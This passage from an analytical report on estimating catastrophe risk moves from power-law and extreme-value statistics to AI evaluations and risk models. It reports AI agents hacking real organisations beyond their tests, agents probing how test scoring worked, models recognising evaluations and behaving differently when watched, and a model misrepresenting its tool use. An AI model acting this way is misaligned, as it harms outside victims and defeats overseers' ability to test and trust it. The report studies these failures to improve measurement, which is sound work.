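Precursors are more useful for finding mistakes in a risk model. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Each of those events happened in a way the models did not include, and one such event is enough to show that a model is incomplete. The National Academy of Engineering adds that precursors can test a model's assumption that failures are independent, because linked failures will occur together more often than the model predicts.

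### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Analysts can also skip the intermediate steps and look only at the size of past events. Small wars, terrorist attacks and earthquakes are common, large ones are rare, and the relationship is often close to a power law. Above some cut-off c, the share of events that reach size x is

P(size ≥ x) = (x/c)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. A smaller exponent means that very large events are more common. The usual estimate of a from n events above the cut-off is

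a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/c).

In 2013, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard applied this approach to terrorism, using data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next largest. Using several models of the tail of the distribution of deaths, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack of that size during the period.

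That range is wide because the probability is sensitive to the exponent in the formula. Among 1,000 attacks that killed at least ten people, roughly the number in their data, the chance that at least one kills 3,000 is 29% with an exponent of 1.4, which is close to their estimate. The chance is 45% with an exponent of 1.3 and 17% with 1.5.

Most disaster records have far fewer than 1,000 large events. Suppose ten industrial accidents in 50 years killed 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 80, 110, 150, 200 and 900 people, and an analyst wants to estimate how often one will kill 10,000. The table shows the formula's estimates for two cut-offs, with and without the largest accident.

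| Cut-off | Accidents used | Exponent | An accident killing 10,000 or more, once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | All ten | 0.51 | 165 years |
| 10 deaths | Without the largest | 0.59 | 330 years |
| 60 deaths | All six | 1.05 | 1,800 years |
| 60 deaths | Without the largest | 1.66 | 48,000 years |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 300. With the higher cut-off, a single accident changes the estimate 27-fold, and luck may determine whether that accident fell just inside or just outside the 50 years. Reporting only one row of this table therefore gives the reader very little information.

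Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, gives a reason to prefer a high cut-off. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough cut-off u approximately follow

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible event. The theory does not say how high the cut-off must be. Raising it makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer events from which to estimate ξ. With five or six events, the data usually can't even show whether ξ is positive.

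The formula also contains no information about what causes or limits large events. In 2018 Clauset fitted a power law to interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. About 50 of the 95 wars had more than 7,000 battle deaths, and the exponent for those was about 0.53. Extending the power law gives a war with a billion battle deaths about once in 1,900 years, and one with ten billion, more than the number of people alive, about once in 6,500 years. Above some size, wars must be rarer than the power law implies, but the data don't show what that size is. New weapons could also make the largest wars more likely than it implies.

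Clauset's main result is that the post-1945 pattern of few large wars would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Until then, the record is compatible with both a permanently safer world and an ordinary quiet spell.

### Asking how a past event could have been worse

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, takes a historical event and asks how it could have turned out worse. The analyst changes the event's location, energy and timing, and the human response, then works out the consequences of each change (Tripathy-Lang, 2020, *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable*).

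Woo's example is an earthquake off southern Sumatra in November 1833, with an estimated magnitude between 8.8 and 9.2. Its tsunami flooded parts of the island but mostly dissipated in the open ocean to the west. If the rupture had begun further north, the waves could have reached India and Sri Lanka. In December 2004, waves from an earthquake further north did reach both countries and killed about 50,000 people there, although they took two hours to arrive. Woo argues that anyone who had considered this possibility when studying the 1833 earthquake could have warned the two countries.

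The example shows persuasively what was possible, but he chose it knowing what happened in 2004. A seismologist working through every large earthquake in the 1990s would have produced hundreds of worse versions, most of which have still not occurred. The method can add a missing scenario to a risk model, but the analyst needs other evidence to estimate its probability. Even a correct warning may not lead to action. Researchers published the size of the 1833 earthquake in 1999, five years before the 2004 earthquake, and emergency planners told Tripathy-Lang that governments rarely pay for protection that quickly without a recent disaster.

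### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

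These incidents are the best candidates so far for near misses for an AI catastrophe. They involved real victims and behaviour the developers had not intended. However, nobody can score them yet by the standards of the nuclear programme.

The published evaluations had given a general warning. In February OpenAI treated a model it was launching, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having "High" capability in hacking, as a precaution. It had not done this for any earlier launch. The rating correctly suggested that AI systems could break into a company, but a capability rating does not measure how likely a system is to attack an outsider that nobody asked it to attack. And if every later system carries the same rating, the rating cannot help predict when incidents will happen, because it will be the same in months with and without one.

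The July attack also fits poorly into many risk models. The attacker in Murray and colleagues' malware example is a criminal group, but no criminals were involved in July, and METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. A model that includes only human attackers cannot represent such an event, much as the NRC's models did not cover 30% of its precursors. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that nuclear-style risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that work in open-ended settings.

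#### What to divide by

The NRC divides by reactor-years, but AI incidents have no agreed denominator, and the choice greatly affects the estimated failure rate. Treating the agents as independent gives a rate of about 58%, the share that joined an attack. But the agents were in contact with one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. If we count the July attack as a single failure, we also need the number of similar tests, which OpenAI would have to disclose. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 0.3% to 45% if OpenAI had run ten tests, and about 0.0003% to 0.06% if it had run 10,000.

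Even a full count of tests might be the wrong denominator for a forecast, because the risk presumably depends on how capable the systems are, how many run at once and what they can access, all of which are changing.

#### Who reports, and what

Sattison explains that the nuclear programme could start quickly because the law already required plants to report faults. He describes compliance as almost total, because the NRC also has inspectors permanently on site and can impose severe penalties. Even so, the NRC notes that plants do not usually file reports when only one of several parallel safety systems fails.

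AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but three of its four categories apply only once someone has been harmed, so a breach that injures nobody may fall outside them. A developer that looked harder for incidents than others, or published more of what it found, would appear more dangerous. Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to when incidents happened. Anthropic's cases began in April but became public only after the attack on Hugging Face, so a chart of disclosures would show a sudden rise in July whether or not the behaviour had become more common.

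Public databases have a different bias, because their totals rise when journalists take more interest in AI. The AI Incident Database collects reports that members of the public submit, mostly news articles, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news automatically. Both are useful for finding types of harm that nobody had thought of. But most of the incidents they hold, such as faked videos and false answers from chatbots, may be as unrelated to a catastrophe as falls and cuts were to the explosion at Texas City.

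According to the National Academy of Engineering, any reporting system must set its threshold low enough to capture dangerous events that nobody anticipated, without swamping analysts with trivial reports. It also warns that for a new technology it may be impossible to define precisely what people should report. A sensible response would be to set a threshold for routine reports and add a category for anything that surprises the developer.

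#### How far along the path

Whether the July attack was close to a catastrophe depends on the steps that were still missing. The agents would have needed a more harmful aim, access to systems on which many lives depend, and the ability to keep going after people noticed them. No tested estimate exists for any of these. The record of past incidents barely helps. If we count ten such incidents and no catastrophes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next incident becomes one is still 26%.

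The attack is more informative about a single safeguard, the developer's ability to notice what its own agents are doing. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Risk models that assume a developer will stop a runaway system within hours should now use a lower probability for that step, though one case isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

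We can ask Woo's questions about the same event. The agents could have attacked a hospital network instead of a software company, there could have been 100,000 of them instead of 1,200, or the victim could have been an organisation with no security staff. We cannot observe how likely any of these changes was. But developers can measure how long they take to detect and stop their own agents by staging incidents without warning the staff who must respond.

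## Experiments on whether AI test scores track danger

Developers can also run experiments on the indicators they use to judge whether a system is dangerous. The path from an AI test score to a catastrophe has five stages. First, the system scores well on a test. Second, it has the same capability outside the test. Third, it either raises people's success at something harmful (uplift) or tends to act harmfully on its own. Fourth, someone, or the system itself, attempts harm. Fifth, the attempt succeeds. Experiments can test some links between these stages much better than others.

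| Link | What an experiment can do |
|---|---|
| Test score to real capability | Set the system different tasks that need the same skill |
| Capability to uplift | Give some people access to the system at random and compare results |
| Behaviour in tests to behaviour in use | Forecast misbehaviour rates before release and count afterwards |
| Uplift or tendency to attempted harm | Very little, because the number of attackers depends on their motives |
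| Attempted harm to realised harm | Stage attacks on practice targets, one step at a time |

A test score can be weakly correlated with realised harm even when each stage between them is fairly strongly correlated with the next. Suppose each of the four correlations is 0.7. If the relationships are linear and each stage depends only on the one before it, the score's correlation with harm is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in harm.

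### Measuring the right thing and predicting the outcome

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a hacking test made of puzzles whose solutions are online may partly measure memory. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome, such as how much damage hackers do with a system's help. The hacking test might still predict damage if systems with good memories also tend to be good at hacking.

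Researchers need to know both the score and the outcome for several systems to establish predictive validity. With six systems and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Newer systems also score higher on almost every test and have more users, so even a test of poetry writing might correlate with losses from AI-assisted crime.

Murray and colleagues set three criteria for a benchmark that serves as a key risk indicator. The best systems must still score well below the maximum. The research community must accept the benchmark, which the team judges by citations and use on influential leaderboards. The tasks must also match the behaviour in the risk scenario, and the team asks independent experts to verify this.

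They add three restrictions to simplify their estimates. They exclude benchmarks graded by another AI system, because a change to the grader makes old scores incomparable with new ones. They prefer a few substantial, realistic tasks to many small questions. They also require a clear order of difficulty, so that they can assume a system that can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones.

The experts' check on relevance supports construct validity. But a benchmark could meet all six criteria without any evidence that higher-scoring systems lead to more harm. Murray and colleagues consider reports of real AI incidents too scarce for robust statistical analysis, so they could hardly have required such evidence. Two of their criteria can also conflict, because a benchmark needs time to collect citations, and by then the best systems may score close to the maximum.

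Developers' own thresholds have a similar gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company should use a risk model to justify each threshold and its safeguards. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and the median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39%.

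### A randomised trial of uplift

Biology has the best evidence on whether high scores translate into uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. The LLMs were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

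The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

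The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since the upper 95% limit for the group with AI is about 13%. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial doesn't rule out an effect of that size. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, it would have needed about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

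Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 90% of sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but this comparison leaves out dropouts and so loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reached a late step had usually passed the earlier ones.

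Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The model that produced the 1.42 estimate gives 1.32 for completing the three core tasks. A simple risk model might instead multiply 1.42 across three steps, which would give about 2.9 and overstate the effect. One likely reason for the difference is that AI helped unevenly. It gave participants useful instructions for cell culture but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, which few people completed.

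### From computer tasks to laboratory work

Uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models of the same generation, including some of the same models.

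The two intervals, 0.74 to 2.62 and 2.63 to 6.87, do not quite overlap, but the ratios measure different things. Each ratio also depends on how well people do without AI. In cell culture, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The contrast is still evidence against inferring laboratory uplift directly from a written benchmark.

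Both studies found that people got less from the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues report that the models alone often beat novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys hands-on skills better than text, and that novices may not notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate what untrained people can do with a system, and the trial may understate what they could do with more practice.

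The trial compared AI with no AI rather than strong systems with weak ones, so it does not test whether a higher benchmark score means more uplift. To test that, researchers would need to run similar trials on systems with different scores.

The trial also provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies only to novices using mid-2025 models, and two new models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for the most advanced systems. Better models could make fewer errors in cloning, and users are becoming more skilled. By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 system.

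### Scores that reach the ceiling

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon has no maximum score, so in principle it should keep separating the best systems after they have mastered ordinary benchmarks.

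The measure still has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks. If a system solved every task, no finite horizon would fit the results best. This is the same separation problem as in the table where every event had the warning sign.

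Estimates become imprecise well before that point, because few tasks are long enough to distinguish the best systems. Suppose only five tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, and one system solves four of them while another solves three. The 95% intervals for their success rates, 28% to 99% and 15% to 95%, overlap so much that the result is only weak evidence that the first system is better.

A score at a test's ceiling can still trigger a safeguard if the threshold is below the ceiling. If a developer had promised to act at a horizon of eight hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would be enough to require action. But evaluators can't tell from that score how far past the threshold a system has gone, or whether its successor is more dangerous. They can add harder tasks, but any evidence linking the old scores to real capability or uplift may not apply to the new ones.

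### Systems that recognise tests

Tests of a system's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities, assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers gave records of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

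That result shows that the tests are recognisable, but not that GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested while it worked. Williams and colleagues checked for this by searching the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model wrote in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. According to an automated monitor, such reasoning also affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations. The true rates could be higher, since a monitor can detect only what the model writes down.

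A little algebra shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test cases that a system recognises, r₁ its misbehaviour rate when it recognises a test, and r₂ its rate otherwise. The rate that evaluators observe is

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

Suppose the system behaves perfectly whenever it believes it is being tested and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.01% of them. In real use, even if it mistook 5% of conversations for tests, it would misbehave in 0.95% of conversations, which is 95 times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the test rate, but would not bring that estimate closer to the rate in real use.

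Tests can also overstate the danger, because a system that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do in a real situation. Evaluators can't correct the observed rate in either direction unless they know how recognising a test affects the system's behaviour.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

Williams and colleagues tried to make their tests look like ordinary use. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, removed the personal details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and they used the resulting rate to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. On all three of their measures, signs of test recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

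The study then compared forecasts with actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. It drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

That is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's would also get most of them roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this simple rule in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It beat the rule in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where forecasts are most useful, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 11%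 of the time.

Unlike the rule, the simulation can forecast whether a rate will rise or fall. Where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an existing set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment.

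These are among the most direct tests of whether behaviour before release predicts behaviour in use, but OpenAI ran them on its own models. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates, though it had updated its method after the model's release. The same grader scored behaviour before release and in use, so any misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

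Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. Its average error was 2.44-fold using conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private data. Agents that edit files and use other software are harder to simulate because their actions depend on the state of other systems. In a trial on OpenAI employees' coding work, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate those systems. At first, a detector classified the simulated record as the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had more information about the original work, this rose to 49.5%, close to the rate expected from guessing. The result shows that the simulation looked realistic to that detector, but not that it accurately forecasts what agents will do.

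### Forecasting rare outputs

Simulating ordinary use works poorly for the rarest failures, which matter most for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including the failure even once. If it didn't, testers could conclude only that the rate was probably below about three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. Over a billion real conversations, the failure would happen about 100 times.

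*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring a request's elicitation probability p, the chance that any one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The same request can produce a different answer each time, so a request that a model refuses in one test may succeed on another attempt. A model can therefore pass a test of 1,000 requests without a failure even though some of those requests have a p of 1 in 10,000.

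The extreme-value step predicts how large the highest p will be among many more requests. They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, for the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. The score that only one request in n exceeds then satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

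As a simplified example with only two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a p of at least 1 in 10⁶ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 10⁴. This tenfold increase in rarity cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase cuts it by another third.

| Number of requests | Highest p to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
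| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to luck in the test. If the measured value for 1,000 requests had been 1 in 3,000, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 1 in 15, four times as high. Using ten points instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A system may be unsafe even if its highest p is low. If 100,000 requests each have a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%.

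To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and used separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to stand in for real use. They compared the forecast for the highest p in each large set with the actual value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those that used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

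The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3,000-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute one. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

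Those tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same dangerous answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a key word. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, again with small errors. But they used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it would do as an agent.

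In all of these checks, the small and large sets came from the same source, so the results support extrapolating only to more requests of the same kind. Real attackers change their requests when one fails, and users find new purposes for new systems. Jones and colleagues did not test either kind of change. Their largest set was also at most 1,000 times the size of the small one, while real systems answer billions of requests a day.

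*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure through deliberate search does not reveal its probability. Importance sampling can both find failures and estimate how often they occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sampling from the altered version, and weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In 500 ordinary samples, there is only a 5% chance of seeing one. If the altered version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 500 samples will contain about 50, each with an average weight of 1/1,000. Adding those weights and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. The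 estimate will be too low if the original can produce kinds of harmful answer that the altered version almost never gives, and it covers only the requests that the evaluator tried.

### What one set of agent tests can support

Tests of agents take much longer than tests of single answers, so their rates are based on far fewer cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, set agents a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of these runs (8.2%, exact 95% confidence interval 4.0% to 14.6%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

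The interval assumes that the runs were independent and alike. They were not independent, because some agents found and reused account details that an agent in another run had left behind, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. One incident therefore made others more likely. The runs were also not alike, because they covered seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions.

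An average over all seven models therefore doesn't describe any one of them. If AISI had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17. The rate for Mythos 5 would then be about 53%, with an interval from 28% to 77%. For the five models with no such runs, the 95% upper limit on their combined rate would be about 3.4%.

Neither figure applies to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the challenge was nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and that nobody had told them not to deceive people. AISI could not yet establish to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, evaluators would have to repeat the runs with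 the filters on, tasks the agents can finish, and the instructions customers give.

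## Risk models and expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

A test score describes an AI system, so estimating the probability of a catastrophe from it requires assumptions about who will use the system, what they will attack and how much damage will follow. Risk modelers write those assumptions down and calculate the result, while experts answering a survey combine similar assumptions in their heads and report only the result.

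### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

One of the first systematic attempts to model AI risk in numbers covers hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to state spies who steal data. Each model estimates the expected loss per year as

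number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using crime data, case studies and specialists' advice. They then estimated how AI would change each factor. Their key risk indicators were the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each task, an expert imagined attackers with an AI system that could complete it and everything easier. The expert then gave a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. One model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, has ten factors, so each expert made 50 such estimates.

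Nine of the 43 specialists invited took part, and only for the small-firm ransomware model. For the other eight models, an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the answers of five imaginary experts. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values, which gives a spread of possible losses.

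In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, they appeared to lower it, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker. The simulated experts also tended to replace a wide range skewed toward high losses with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the average. For example, if an attack without AI costs $1 million nine times in ten and $50 million the tenth time, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who puts the cost with AI at $2 million, give or take $1 million, has doubled the usual loss but cut the average by two thirds.

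For the one model that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were up to ten or more times as large as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### A chain of four steps

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product, because each model breaks the attack into steps that must all succeed. A hypothetical attack with four steps, for example, succeeds only if all four steps do.

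| Step | Chance of success | Whole attack if this chance doubles | Whole attack if this step always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Spread to other machines | 40% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Avoid detection | 20% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Extort a payment | 10% | 0.8% | 4% |

The whole attack succeeds 0.4% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1). If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Doubling the chance of success at any one of the four steps would double the loss, and if AI doubled all four, the loss would rise 16-fold, to $320 million. AI has the most room to increase the risk at the hardest step, because it could raise the chance of extorting a payment tenfold (from 0.1) but can at most double the chance of breaking in (from 0.5).

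Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If the expert is too optimistic at every step, the product will be wrong by a factor of 16.

The steps may also be correlated, because a careless firm is easier to attack at every stage. Suppose the chance of success at each step is 1.5 times the figure in the table for the half of targets that are weakly defended, and 0.5 times that figure for the half that are well defended. The average for each step is unchanged, but the attack now succeeds against 2.025% of the weakly defended targets and 0.025% of the well-defended ones, or about 1% overall. Multiplying the four averages gives 0.4%, which understates the overall chance by a factor of about 2.5.

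Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the right answers are 50%, 50%, 28% and 15%, because an attacker who has reached the later steps is probably facing a weak target. The method works only if experts make this adjustment. An expert who pictures an average target at every step will answer 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%.

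According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their parameters as independent, although AI skills tend to improve together. Estimating the correlations takes a lot more work, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and one with ten has 45.

### Networks that update on evidence

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a more flexible structure, the Bayesian network, and illustrate it with AI-assisted phishing. Each node is a variable, such as how autonomously an AI system can work. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. The analyst supplies starting probabilities for nodes with no incoming arrows and a table of conditional probabilities for each of the others.

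In an invented network with three nodes, a new system has a 30% chance of being highly autonomous. The chance that criminals use it to cause intolerable damage is 40% if it is highly autonomous and 5% if it is not. Testers try to make the system carry out a practice attack, which works 90% of the time if it is highly autonomous and 20% of the time if it is not.

Before the practice attack, the risk of intolerable damage is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. If the attack works, the chance that the system is highly autonomous rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, and the risk rises to 28%. If the attack fails, the risk falls to about 7%. The analyst can also reason backwards from the damage. If it occurred, the chance that the system was highly autonomous would be 77%.

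The practice attack provides evidence about autonomy but not about the 40% and 5% probabilities, which nobody has observed. If the 40% should have been 10%, a successful practice attack would raise the risk only from 6.5% to 8.3%. Jackson and colleagues consider it an advantage that Bayesian networks need no history of catastrophes. This helps when organising what people believe, but the probabilities still need a source.

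One proposed method treats an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary cases, which real data can then outweigh. Suppose an expert expects 20% of a type of attack to succeed, and the analyst counts this opinion as ten cases. If 12 of 30 real attacks then succeed, the estimate rises to 35%. If the analyst had counted the opinion as 100 cases, it would rise only to about 25%. There are no real cases of AI catastrophe, so the estimate stays at whatever the expert said.

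Large Bayesian networks are also hard to quantify, because a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 conditional probabilities. A standard network cannot include feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

### Checks of coherence and checks of truth

The workshop paper suggests several checks that an analyst can run without waiting for a catastrophe. Some test whether a model is coherent, meaning that its parts and its builders' beliefs are consistent with one another. Others test whether some part of the model is true.

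Sensitivity analysis tests coherence by varying each input over its plausible range and recording how far the result moves. In the four-step example, if the chance of extorting a payment could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the expected loss runs from $10 million to $40 million, so better evidence about that step would be valuable. If the result hardly changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less, provided the model's structure is right. The cyber models, for example, leave out most of what defenders would do in response to AI, and varying the existing inputs would not reveal that omission.

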